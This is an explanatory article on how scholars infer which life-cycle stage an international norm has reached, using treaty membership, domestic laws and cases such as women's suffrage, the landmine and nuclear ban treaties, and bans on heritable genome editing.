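# How to Tell Which Life-Cycle Stage an International Norm Has Reached

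## What the stages of a norm are and why they must be inferred

International relations scholars define a norm as a shared standard of appropriate behavior for actors of a given kind, usually states. Two examples are the expectations that armies spare enemy medics and that governments let women vote. Neither existed internationally in 1850. Both started with a few campaigners who won over a few governments, then spread until most people stopped arguing about them.

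The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the standard account of how norms develop, the norm life cycle, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). It has three stages. During norm emergence, advocates try to persuade a first group of states to adopt the norm. The norm reaches a tipping point when enough states have adopted it for imitation and pressure to spread it further. During the norm cascade that follows, many states adopt the norm quickly, often without any demand for it at home. During internalization, people take the norm for granted and no longer debate it much.

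Nobody can directly observe which stage a norm has reached. A norm consists of what a community expects of its members, and those expectations must be inferred from evidence such as treaties, laws, speeches, excuses and answers to opinion polls. A claim that a ban on some weapon has "cascaded" is therefore an inference, and the evidence may conflict. The same difficulty arises with norms that people are only now proposing, including limits on autonomous weapons and on the development of advanced AI.

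### What counts as a norm

Before asking what stage a norm has reached, one has to check that the norm exists. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, breaks the usual definition into three parts: a sense of "ought", an actor, and a specific action that others expect of that actor. "Good governments ought to regulate elections so that they are free and fair" has all three. The members of a community must also share the expectation, and it must be specific enough for them to identify a violator.

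An idea that lacks one of these parts is not a norm. Without the "ought", it is only a habit. American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody shames the ones who don't. Without the actor, it is a moral principle. A society may agree that nobody should have to live on the streets, yet have no one to blame when people do. Jurkovich considers "sustainable development" a moral principle. Other scholars had wondered why this supposed norm failed to change states' behavior as the life cycle would predict. She argues that it is not a norm because it doesn't specify who must do what.

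Law is a harder case, because a law can contain all three parts on paper but may lack the shared belief. A legislature can pass a law that few people know or care about. Jurkovich's main example is the right to food. Nearly every state has ratified at least one binding agreement that makes governments responsible for it. Yet when the United Kingdom reported at least four million people without secure access to food, other governments did not shame it at the United Nations. She concludes that the right to food is a law but not a norm.

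Jurkovich also separates norms from standards that are admirable but optional. In April 2017 forty-one donors, most of them states, pledged six billion dollars in humanitarian aid for Syria. The pledges earned praise, but it is doubtful that a state would have faced any social penalty for breaking its pledge. Praise is therefore weak evidence of a norm, since people praise generosity as readily as they praise doing one's duty. She goes further and treats the response to a violation as both necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm, and verbal justification as neither.

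That is probably too strict in both directions. States have no occasion to react to violations of a norm that nobody breaks, and some justifications are better evidence of a norm than praise is. Finnemore and Sikkink note that the United States explained at length why it had to go on using land mines in South Korea. They argue that it would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against mines. A government that excuses itself in this way seems to expect disapproval, which would be unlikely if everyone regarded the standard as optional.

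"Norm" in this literature carries no approval. Slavery and imperialism once rested on norms too, because enough people thought them proper.

Under Jurkovich's definition, a norm exists only once a community shares it, so what advocates promote during emergence, the first stage of the life cycle, is not yet a norm. "Proposed norm" is a more accurate name and doesn't suggest that the advocates have already partly succeeded.

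### Who spreads a norm, and why

A norm's emergence depends on what Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, individuals or groups with strong views about how their community should behave. For example, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work from, either one they build or an existing body such as the United Nations. Their motives are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea, although many also come to see their own interests differently.

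Norm entrepreneurs rely on persuasion, and much of that involves choosing the right description. Campaigners against female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies value male circumcision. They gained support once they called it mutilation and classed it as violence against women.

If persuasion works, the proposed norm reaches a tipping point, which rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted it. Which states adopt it also matters. A state is critical if the norm's purpose cannot be achieved without it, so a country that produces land mines matters more to a ban on mines than one that never had any. Not every critical state has to adopt the norm. The norm against land mines cascaded even though the United States refused to join the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that scholars had no theory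 of why norms tip and could not predict when one would. Researchers therefore date tipping points afterwards.

In the cascade, states that have already adopted the norm take over the work of promoting it, along with international organizations and networks of advocates. They socialize other states by praising those that adopt the norm, censuring those that don't, backing this up with sanctions or rewards, and monitoring compliance. Governments give in because they care about their standing. They want legitimacy abroad, partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries think of them. They also want to show that they belong, and their leaders want to be respected by others and to think well of themselves.

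Women's suffrage is an unusually clear example of the change in mechanism. In the quantitative study that Finnemore and Sikkink rely on, no country before 1930 gave women the vote without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organizations, but after 1930 countries did so without it. It took more than eighty years from the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 for the first twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, and about forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years.

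Hardly anyone campaigns for a norm during internalization. Much of the process happens through the professions. Lawyers, soldiers, doctors and economists learn during their training what their field regards as proper, and carry it into the ministries and international bodies that employ them. The rest happens through repetition. Asking about motives makes less sense at this stage, because actors no longer weigh whether to conform.

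### What each stage should look like from outside

Each mechanism should leave different evidence. Where persuasion drives adoption, people should argue openly over the norm's merits, and the early adopters should be countries with strong domestic campaigns. Where social pressure drives it, states without such campaigns should join too, and those that have not joined should start to explain why. Conduct may well lag behind commitment, since a government that joins for its reputation gets much of the benefit just by signing. Where habit has taken over, there should be less debate, and the rule should appear in manuals, training and routine practice.

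| Evidence | Emergence | Cascade | Internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties | None, or a text that a small group of states promotes | Many states join within a few years, including some critical states | Nearly all relevant states belong, and membership is uncontroversial |
| Domestic law | A few early laws, each after a strong local campaign | Laws spread to countries that had no campaign | Officials apply the rule as routine, and nobody seriously proposes repeal |
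| Speech | Advocates argue for the norm; many states ignore or reject it | States endorse the norm, and holdouts explain why they stay out | Little discussion of whether the norm is right |
| Conduct | Mostly unchanged | Uneven, and often behind what states have signed | Most actors conform without deliberating |
| Reactions to violations | Protest from advocates and few others | Censure from many states, sometimes with sanctions | Broad condemnation; violators deny or hide what they did |

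Few real norms will fit one column neatly. When women's suffrage began to cascade around 1930, no worldwide treaty required it. The first intergovernmental agency for women's issues, founded in 1928, covered only the Americas, but the norm spread in much the same way elsewhere. An observer who looked only at the top row would have missed the start of the cascade. The speech row can also mislead, because silence can mean that everyone accepts a norm or that nobody has thought of it.

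Elapsed time is even less useful for identifying a norm's stage. Women's suffrage took eighty years to emerge and another forty to cascade, whereas the norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty.

### Why the norm and the behavior need separate measures

Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from the behavior that researchers hope to explain with it. The conduct row of the table is still the most tempting one to use, because people ultimately care about conduct.

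Suppose a researcher notices that most states do not use land mines, infers that a norm forbids them, and then cites the norm to explain why those states do not use mines. This reasoning is circular, and no observation could count against it. If the same states began laying mines tomorrow, the researcher would say that the norm had collapsed and that its collapse had caused the change. To avoid this, the researcher needs evidence of some other kind, such as what governments say about mines or how they treat a country that lays them.

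Even apart from the circularity, conduct is ambiguous. A country with peaceful borders may own no mines and have no opinion about them. The ambiguity is worst for a restraint norm, which is a norm against building, deploying or using something that actors could build, deploy or use. Actors who refrain may be following the norm, but they may also be deterred by cost, lack of need or fear of retaliation. Conduct can also make a norm seem absent when it exists. Judged by conduct alone, the American minefields in Korea would be evidence against a norm on mines, although the American explanations for them tend to confirm it.

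Scholars disagree about how far behavior should count as evidence of a norm. In *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, Simmons and Jo assess international criminal law by beliefs, rhetoric and actions together, and they include rebel groups and ordinary publics as well as states. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann count compliance as one of four indicators of a norm's robustness, as Stimmer (2025) discusses in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*. Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2024), however, argue in *Rethinking Norm Change* that a focus on behavioral measures has held the field back.

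Researchers can use a score that includes compliance to describe how well a norm is doing, but not to explain why states comply, because compliance is already part of the score.

The life-cycle model does not fully separate a norm's stage from compliance with it. Finnemore and Sikkink describe conformity with an internalized norm as "almost automatic", and García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, objects that this makes compliance part of the stage. She would call a norm internalized when it has formal validity and those concerned also recognize it socially and culturally, whether or not they always obey it. The difference matters for her test case, the ban on torture. President George W. Bush kept affirming that the United States did not torture while his administration used interrogation methods that many others regarded as torture. Judged by compliance, the norm had failed,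 but judged by validity it was still in place, since he claimed to be respecting it. Her definition is better for inferring a stage because it does not include conduct, which can then be explained separately.

### Stage and strength

A norm's stage is its position in a sequence, while its strength, which many authors call robustness, is the degree to which a community expects its members to follow it. Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2021), in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, define strength as "the extent of collective expectations related to a principled idea". According to Stimmer, a norm grows stronger as those expectations become clearer, more actors hold them, or they cover more situations.

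A norm's strength can change while its stage stays the same, although the two often rise together and so are easy to confuse. In 2001 the United States and Brazil disputed whether measures to widen access to HIV medicines broke international patent rules or fell under an exception for health emergencies. The Doha Declaration settled that the exception applied. In Stimmer's terms, the agreement strengthened the norm by making expectations clearer, but nothing in the episode resembles a move from one stage to the next.

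A norm can also weaken, and the original model has no stage for that. Rosemary Foot warned in 2006 that the norm against torture might be eroding even though the legal prohibition remained in place. García Iommi adds regression as a fourth stage, for norms that become obsolete, change or give way to others.

Both measures apply to a particular population. A norm may be routine among the states of one region and barely discussed elsewhere, or firm among diplomats and weak among their publics. A claim that a norm has cascaded is therefore incomplete unless it specifies among whom. Scholars also don't agree on how to measure a norm's strength. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, found that assessments still vary widely with the concepts behind them and often reach competing conclusions.

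Finnemore and Sikkink say that a norm will not inevitably complete the life cycle, and that many emergent norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement against alcohol, for example, was a powerful international campaign with many of the same people behind it as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it failed to win a critical mass of states. Active campaigners, a draft treaty and a first group of sympathetic governments are therefore good evidence that someone has proposed a norm, but only weak evidence that a cascade will follow.

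## Treaty signatures and ratifications

Treaty membership is the easiest evidence of a norm's stage to collect. Governments join treaties by formal acts on recorded dates, so anyone can plot the number of members over time. Interpreting that number takes more care, because the acts commit states to different things and states perform them for different reasons.

### What each act commits a state to

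The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets out the general rules. Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to carry it out. Unless the treaty makes signature binding, a signatory only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", and it can end that duty by making clear that it will not join. A signatory accepts the treaty as binding when it later ratifies it. A state that never signed can often join in one step, called accession.

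A state may ratify a treaty years after signing it. According to Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, the Dutch government's record of the landmine treaty, the Marshall Islands signed in December 1997 and ratified in March 2025. Greece said when it signed that it would ratify once it could meet the conditions for implementing the treaty, and it did so in 2003. A signature shows that a government wants to be seen supporting the norm. Ratification is better evidence of acceptance because it commits the state to real duties and, in many countries, requires parliament's consent.

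A reservation lets a state join a treaty while excluding or changing the effect of particular provisions for itself. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and a treaty can forbid them altogether. In most other cases, a member that does not object within twelve months counts as having accepted the reservation, so a lack of objections may reflect only inattention.

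States also attach declarations about how they interpret a treaty. Canada, which hosted the signing of the landmine treaty, declared that merely taking part in joint operations with non-members who use mines would not count as assisting them. Australia, the Czech Republic, Poland and Serbia made similar declarations. These states count as members just as Mexico does, but they accepted a narrower rule than Mexico, which joined without a declaration.

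A treaty usually enters into force after a set number of ratifications, and only then does it bind the states that have consented to it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest in a footnote that entry into force may be a useful proxy for the critical mass at which a norm can be said to exist. The proxy is convenient but poor, because negotiators choose the number in advance and can set it low if they want the treaty to start early. The landmine treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999 for 44 states, about a quarter of the world's states.

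Withdrawal frees a state from its future duties under the treaty, but not from duties it has under other international law. If the treaty has no clause on withdrawal, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. Withdrawal is more informative than a failure to join because a government that leaves must publicly reverse its position, as five European members of the landmine treaty did in 2025. A treaty does not lapse merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, so it can remain in force while support for the underlying norm declines.

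### The one-third threshold

Finnemore and Sikkink's claim that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them rests on two cases. By 1930, twenty states had given women the vote, about a third of those that then existed, and the burst of adoptions came after that. By May 1997, sixty states, again about a third, supported a ban on land mines. They write that a cascade followed and that 124 states "ratified" the treaty in December 1997.

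That last statement is wrong. The treaty only opened for signature on 3 December 1997, as Landmine Monitor's *Status of the Convention* (2014) confirms. Verdragenbank lists 123 signatures that month, 121 of them in the first two days. The more common figure is 122, which also appears in *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a page by Cambodia's mine-clearance agency, CMAC. Only Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified in December 1997. Suriname became the 124th state to accept the treaty as binding in May 2002.

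The land mine case still holds after the correction, but it looks different. States' public support for a ban did double in seven months, but the number of states that had consented to be bound by the treaty rose from three to sixty by late January 1999 and then took more than two and a half years to double. A researcher could therefore date adoption of the norm by a third of states to May 1997 (declared support), December 1997 (signatures) or January 1999 (ratifications). States had no treaty text to adopt in May 1997, since negotiators concluded it only in September.

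The signatures also form an unusual kind of cascade. Governments that sign within two days of each other at a ceremony decided to do so during the preceding months, so they are not imitating one another at the ceremony. Their separate decisions appear as a single jump because they all sign at the same event. Any evidence of imitation lies in the order in which governments announced their support between May and December.

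France and Britain were critical states for the land mine ban because both produced land mines. Both decided in mid-1997 to support the treaty, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest this may have contributed to the cascade later that year. The two countries had also been essential to the spread of the first Geneva Convention some 130 years earlier. Finnemore and Sikkink count some other states as critical because of their moral stature, even if they aren't essential to a norm's purpose. Their example is South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose support for the land mine treaty influenced other African governments.

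Only the criterion of purpose helps much in judging a norm's stage. An analyst can list the countries that make or use a weapon before any campaign against it begins, then check how many have joined the treaty. Moral stature is harder to identify beforehand, because almost any group of early adopters will include some admired country, and its influence becomes apparent only once others have followed it.

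### What changed in the suffrage case

The evidence on women's suffrage is better, because researchers studied the causes of adoption as well as the number of adopters. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) applies event-history analysis to 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. This method follows each country until it adopts and estimates which conditions raised its chance of adopting in a given year. It can therefore show whether a condition, such as a strong suffrage movement at home, mattered as much to late adopters as to early ones.

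Over the century, national political and organizational factors came to have less influence on whether a country adopted women's suffrage, and its international links came to have more. Finnemore and Sikkink draw on this study to contrast adoptions before and after 1930. They report that the most likely adopters before 1930 were Western countries with strong national women's movements. They also use the case to argue against the simpler explanation that weaker states copy the most powerful ones. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

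The adoption of women's suffrage sped up less sharply around 1930 than Finnemore and Sikkink's starting date suggests. They count the eighty-two years of emergence from the Seneca Falls Convention, when no country had yet adopted women's suffrage, and on that count the yearly rate of adoption rose about tenfold after 1930. Counting from 1893, when New Zealand became the first country to give women the vote, the rate rose between four and five times. That is still a large increase, but many new states came into existence in the late 1940s, and a country that writes women's suffrage into its first constitution adds to both the number of adopters and the number of states.

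Some countries also adopted women's suffrage for reasons other than pressure from peer governments. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that in 28 percent of the countries where women won the vote, a conqueror or colonial power imposed it. In another 15 percent, it came with a reform that enfranchised all citizens. The largest group, at 44 percent, extended the vote to women gradually, after some men already had it. Teele argues that politicians in this group supported reform when they faced electoral competition and expected women to vote for their party.

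This is a rival explanation for part of the curve, although the two are compatible. Electoral calculation can explain when a parliament acted, while the international norm explains why votes for women were a respectable proposal by then. An occupying power that imposed women's suffrage presumably also thought it a normal feature of a modern state. Even so, the raw count overstates how many governments independently accepted the norm.

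### Why the curve proves so little

Adoptions of a successful norm, plotted over time, usually form an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle, and a flat top when few states remain. The steep part is consistent with a cascade, because imitation would produce this shape. Suppose a share *s* of states has adopted the norm, and each remaining state's chance of adopting rises in proportion to *s*. New adoptions are then proportional to *s* × (1 − *s*), which is small at both ends and largest in the middle.

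But states that ignore each other entirely can produce the same shape. Suppose each government adopts when its own circumstances are right, perhaps when incomes or education reach some level, and these dates follow a bell curve. The running total of adoptions is then also an S. With suitable scaling, it stays within about one percentage point of the curve produced by influence, or roughly two states out of 197. No real adoption record is clean enough to distinguish the two curves by shape. A shared event, such as the end of a war, can also make many states adopt at once without any of them influencing the others.

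In the simple imitation model, moreover, adoption speeds up most sharply when about a fifth of states have joined and is fastest at half, so nothing special happens at one-third. A real tipping point would require another mechanism, such as governments feeling embarrassed only once holdouts look unusual. That is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from states' reasons for joining. Ramirez and colleagues found that the causes of adoption changed, which would support a cascade even if the adoption curve had been a straight line.

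Looking back at successful norms also cannot show whether the one-third threshold predicts anything. Every norm that nearly all states now accept must at some point have had the support of a third of them, just as it once had the support of a tenth and later of a half. To test the threshold, a researcher would need a list of proposed norms drawn up without regard to how they turned out, and would then count how many of those that reached a third went on to spread quickly, compared with those that stalled at a quarter. Finnemore and Sikkink offer two successes and mention the failure of temperance, but give no count of states for it.

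They say only that tipping rarely comes before a third of states have adopted a norm, which leaves open what happens afterwards. The threshold is therefore a reason to doubt that a cascade has begun when only thirty states have signed a treaty, but it doesn't imply that one will follow once seventy have.

### Who joins, and whether joining changes anything

A treaty's long list of members may include states that joined without meaning to comply and states that had nothing to change. Most of the research on this concerns human rights treaties. Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified generally behaved better than those that had not, but breaches were common. Hathaway adds in *Two Cheers International Law*, an essay for general readers, that the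 difference was not very large. On average, the torture practices of countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture were nearly indistinguishable from those of countries that had not.

Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty also expresses a position. Where monitoring is weak, a government can get credit for taking that position without changing its conduct. This fits the life-cycle model reasonably well. Rousseau (2018), in *Power, Mechanisms, and Denunciations*, summarizes the "spiral model" of how governments come to accept human rights. In that model, ratification belongs to the fourth of five phases, when a government stops questioning whether the norm is valid, and its behavior changes only in the fifth.

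Comparing members with non-members cannot show whether a treaty had any effect, even if the conduct scores are unbiased. If well-behaved states are more willing to join, members will look better even though the treaty did nothing. A treaty that did some good may seem useless if abusive governments join to relieve pressure on themselves.

Political scientists' sharpest argument over whether treaties change states' conduct concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement. States that accept the article commit to keeping current payments, such as those for imports, free of restrictions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states which accepted it tended to comply. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that this might only be because states already likely to comply were the ones that accepted. She modeled the decision to accept together with later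 conduct, allowing for unobserved factors that influence both, and concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain states.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same journal that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening does not rule out an effect. They also objected that von Stein's method depended on strong statistical assumptions. When they matched states that had accepted the article with similar states that had not, they still found a substantial effect. The two sides continued to disagree about the size of the effect, but both accepted that selection was a problem.

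*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) found that the effects of human rights treaties depend on the country. Treaties have the largest effects where citizens have both a reason to use them and some chance of succeeding, which tends to be in countries that are partly democratic or becoming so. Stable democracies have less to improve, and people in stable autocracies have few courts or organizations through which to press a claim. *Justice Lost* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2007) found that ratification mostly had no effect on the most repressive governments, even many years later. Together, these results explain why the average effect across all countries is so small.

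Insincere ratification is useful evidence of a norm's stage. A government that tortures gains nothing by ratifying a ban on torture unless somebody expects it to ratify, so its ratification is evidence of social pressure. A treaty provides less of that evidence if all its members behaved as it requires before they joined, because its membership may show only which states found it easy to join.

### The nuclear ban treaty

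The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how misleading a count of members can be. The treaty, which opened to all states in 2017, bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. When its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 members and 26 more signatories, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica (2026). Of the 197 states counted in Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), 38 percent were bound by the treaty and 51 percent had signed or joined it.

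The treaty has passed the threshold by numbers alone, but ratifications have not increased rapidly since. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, counted 73 around the time of the members' meeting in March 2025, already more than a third of all states. Only two more states had ratified by November 2026.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists them as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. Allies that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the NATO countries, have also stayed out. All nine nuclear-armed states are critical states in the strict sense, since nobody can abolish nuclear weapons without them. The treaty does better on the looser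 test of moral stature, since South Africa dismantled its own nuclear weapons program and a South African ambassador presided over the review conference.

Supporters can reasonably defend the treaty's pace by pointing to its recent growth. The Ban Monitor finds that the treaty has fewer members than any of the earlier agreements on weapons of mass destruction had at the same age. In recent years, however, its membership has grown much as that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention once did, and both of those are now nearly universal. The Monitor also argues that each new member adds to the political pressure on the nuclear-armed states. NTI reports that opponents consider the treaty divisive and say it could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

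The comparison of pace leaves out which states joined. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain backed the two older treaties from the start. Britain and France joined the landmine ban, but the United States did not. No state with nuclear weapons has signed or joined the nuclear ban, and most of its members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joining required little more of them, so their membership is weak evidence that the norm has changed anyone's mind.

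The proposed norm against nuclear weapons has spread widely enough to resemble a cascade among states that neither own nuclear weapons nor rely on an ally's, but it is still at the emergence stage among the rest. The two groups' positions are also diverging. The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Meanwhile, the nine nuclear-armed states are investing heavily in modernizing and expanding their arsenals, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor.

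A higher total alone would do little to change that assessment. All 54 African states already support the treaty, so more African ratifications would mostly turn declared support into legal duties. Japan or a NATO member would have to give up a form of protection it now relies on, so its ratification would be better evidence that the norm is advancing than twenty more from states that don't rely on such protection.

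## Domestic laws and institutions

Researchers often read a new law, a new agency or a rewritten military manual as evidence that a norm has reached a later stage, because these steps change what people at home must do, whereas signing a treaty is a promise to other governments. Passing a law is also harder than signing a treaty, since anyone who stands to lose from the bill can object in the legislature. Once it passes, prosecutors and courts can apply it without consulting the foreign ministry, and a later government that dislikes it has to repeal it in public. An agency needs funding every year and employs people whose careers depend on the rule. Officers learn a military manual as part of their job, which is how Finnemore and Sikkink expect professions to internalize norms. A defense ministry's policy on autonomous weapons can work in the same way.

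The order of these steps also depends on a country's constitution. Britain usually changes its law before it ratifies a treaty. Dutch courts can apply some treaties directly, so the Netherlands may never pass a separate statute for them. A missing statute is therefore weak evidence that a country has not accepted a norm.

A statute is also evidence about only one country. New Zealand's 1893 women's suffrage law was as binding as any later one, but the international norm had barely begun to emerge.

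### How far one country has come

The political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink designed the spiral model (1999) to track how a government that abuses human rights comes to accept them. It has five phases:

1. **Repression.** The domestic opposition is too weak to challenge the government. This phase ends only if activists abroad gather enough information to put the country on the international agenda.
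2. **Denial.** The government rejects outside criticism, usually by appealing to national sovereignty. The model counts this as progress, because a government under no pressure would have nothing to deny.
3. **Tactical concessions.** The government releases some prisoners or signs an agreement, often to recover foreign aid. This gives its critics at home room to organize.
4. **Prescriptive status.** The government accepts the norm as valid and refers to it when judging its own conduct and that of others, though it may still violate it.
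5. **Rule-consistent behavior.** Compliance becomes habitual, and the courts enforce it.

Countries can stall or fall back, especially in the third phase, when arresting a few leaders may be enough to break a small movement.

The model sets four observable tests for prescriptive status:

- The government has ratified the relevant human rights conventions, including their optional protocols.
- The constitution or domestic law contains the norm.
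- Citizens have an established procedure for complaining about violations.
- Officials acknowledge that the norm is valid whatever audience they are addressing. They no longer dismiss criticism as interference in internal affairs, and they discuss it with their critics.

The second and third tests help identify insincere ratification, since a government that ratifies only for credit abroad has little reason to let its own citizens bring complaints. The fourth is the hardest to apply. Researchers can compare what officials tell different audiences and check whether they hold the same position after foreign pressure eases. They can also look at how a government answers accusations. If it defends itself by citing the norm, apologizes or pays compensation, it probably accepts that the norm applies. Risse and his coauthors also expect a sustained effort to improve, which means the measure again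 includes some conduct.

One study found that human rights norms gained prescriptive status in most of its sample countries between 1985 and 1995. The study attributes this timing to an international process, because the countries had little in common politically and the main human rights covenants had been in force since 1976. A measure of single countries can therefore provide evidence of a cascade when very different countries pass the same tests at about the same time. But the Cold War ended in the middle of that decade, and this shared shock could also have produced some of the clustering.

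In 2000, Andrew Cortell and James Davis proposed a measure that applies to norms of any kind. They assess a norm's domestic salience, meaning its legitimacy in a country's own politics, by examining discourse (whether people at home cite the norm when they argue about policy), institutions (such as laws, procedures and agencies) and the state's actual policies. A norm is most salient when all three reflect it and no rival rule competes with it. The measure is useful mainly for showing where the three differ. For example, a statute that nobody mentions in debate and no ministry acts on is weak evidence of how people in that country regard the norm.

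### Enacting and implementing

In *The Normative Institutionalization-implementation Gap*, Alexander Betts and Phil Orchard study the gap between formally adopting a norm and putting it into practice. Finnemore and Sikkink had treated a norm's meaning as settled when states write it into international rules, but Betts and Orchard argue, as Rousseau explains, that the meaning becomes clear only when officials apply the norm at home. Two countries can therefore adopt the same text and end up with different norms. For example, international law leaves room for disagreement about who counts as a refugee, and Betts found that political elites' incentives shaped how South Africa and Botswana interpreted the term.

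A government may implement a norm poorly because it lacks money, competent officials or control of its own territory, rather than because it is acting in bad faith. Risse and his coauthors added such conditions to the spiral model when they revised it in 2013. They also noted that compliance is harder when the people who promise to end abuses are not the ones committing them, for example when a foreign ministry makes a commitment that the police must carry out.

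Betts and Orchard treat compliance as all or nothing. Rousseau objects that partial compliance can be a stable end point. If she is right, an analyst who finds a half-enforced law should not assume that full enforcement will follow.

### Bans on cloning and heritable genome editing

Reproductive cloning would produce a child who is a genetic copy of another person. Heritable genome editing alters the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos that are then used to start a pregnancy, so descendants may inherit the change. Many countries ban one or both, but no worldwide treaty does. The closest is the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty among 29 European countries that prohibits heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*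 (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still calling for enforceable international rules in October 2026.

Domestic laws showed what states accepted about human cloning better than a United Nations vote did. The UN tried to agree on a cloning treaty in the early 2000s and failed. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The dispute was about cloning embryos for research, which the declaration also covered, so the vote made the norm against cloning babies look more contested than it was. Britain voted against the declaration even though it had made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001.

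*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) provides the most thorough count of national policies on heritable editing. It searched for relevant laws, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties in 106 countries and found some in 96. Seventy-five countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The rest were silent or unclear. An earlier survey of 39 countries, summarized in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, found bans in 29, 25 based on legislation and four on guidelines.

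In November 2026, still no country's law explicitly permitted heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The biggest recent change came in Japan. Its guidelines already barred researchers from implanting edited embryos, but JST, the country's science and technology agency, noted in December 2025 that violations carried no penalty. In July 2026 parliament made implantation a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both. Researchers must also submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026) reports. The law made Japan's commitment much stronger but did not change the number of countries with a ban, because the survey had already counted Japan.

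The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* quotes Marcy Darnovsky, who co-wrote the survey, as concluding that a global agreement "could be within reach". She directs the Center, which campaigns on the issue. The cloning negotiations are a reason for doubt. They broke down over research even though hardly anyone defended cloned babies, and countries are also divided over editing embryos in the laboratory. Twenty-three prohibit it, four of them with exceptions, and eleven explicitly permit it.

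### What a count of laws leaves out

Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explain in *Response to Levrier* that the survey classified countries from their policy texts and did not try to examine each policy in its national context. That was a reasonable way to cover 106 countries, but it means that very different rules count equally.

Domestic laws differ in scope. Lawyers still disagree about whether South Africa's National Health Act prohibits heritable genome editing. The Act forbids manipulating genetic material for the purpose of reproductive cloning, but the same section defines reproductive cloning as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being", which could also describe editing. The country's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient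 advocates objected.

Some bans may also express a different norm. *Words Count*, an article on the quantitative study of norms, warns that researchers can overcount by including behavior that belongs to another norm. Baylis and colleagues' *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*, which list the survey's results by country, classify Bahrain as prohibiting heritable editing only because it prohibits all embryo research, so its ban is little evidence of attitudes to inherited genetic changes in particular. The Holy See, which the survey also includes, objects both to the risk of harming descendants and to in vitro fertilization itself.

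The exceptions to a ban can be wide enough to allow the main proposed use. Panama punishes anyone who alters human genes for a purpose other than eliminating or reducing "a genetic defect or serious illness". Most people who want to allow heritable editing want it for that purpose.

A clause in a US spending law bars the Food and Drug Administration from using that law's money even to acknowledge an application for a trial involving heritable changes to embryos. Because the clause covers only that money, Congress has to repeat it to keep it in effect. Baylis and colleagues count this as a prohibition, but *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes the United States as having a moratorium and no ban.

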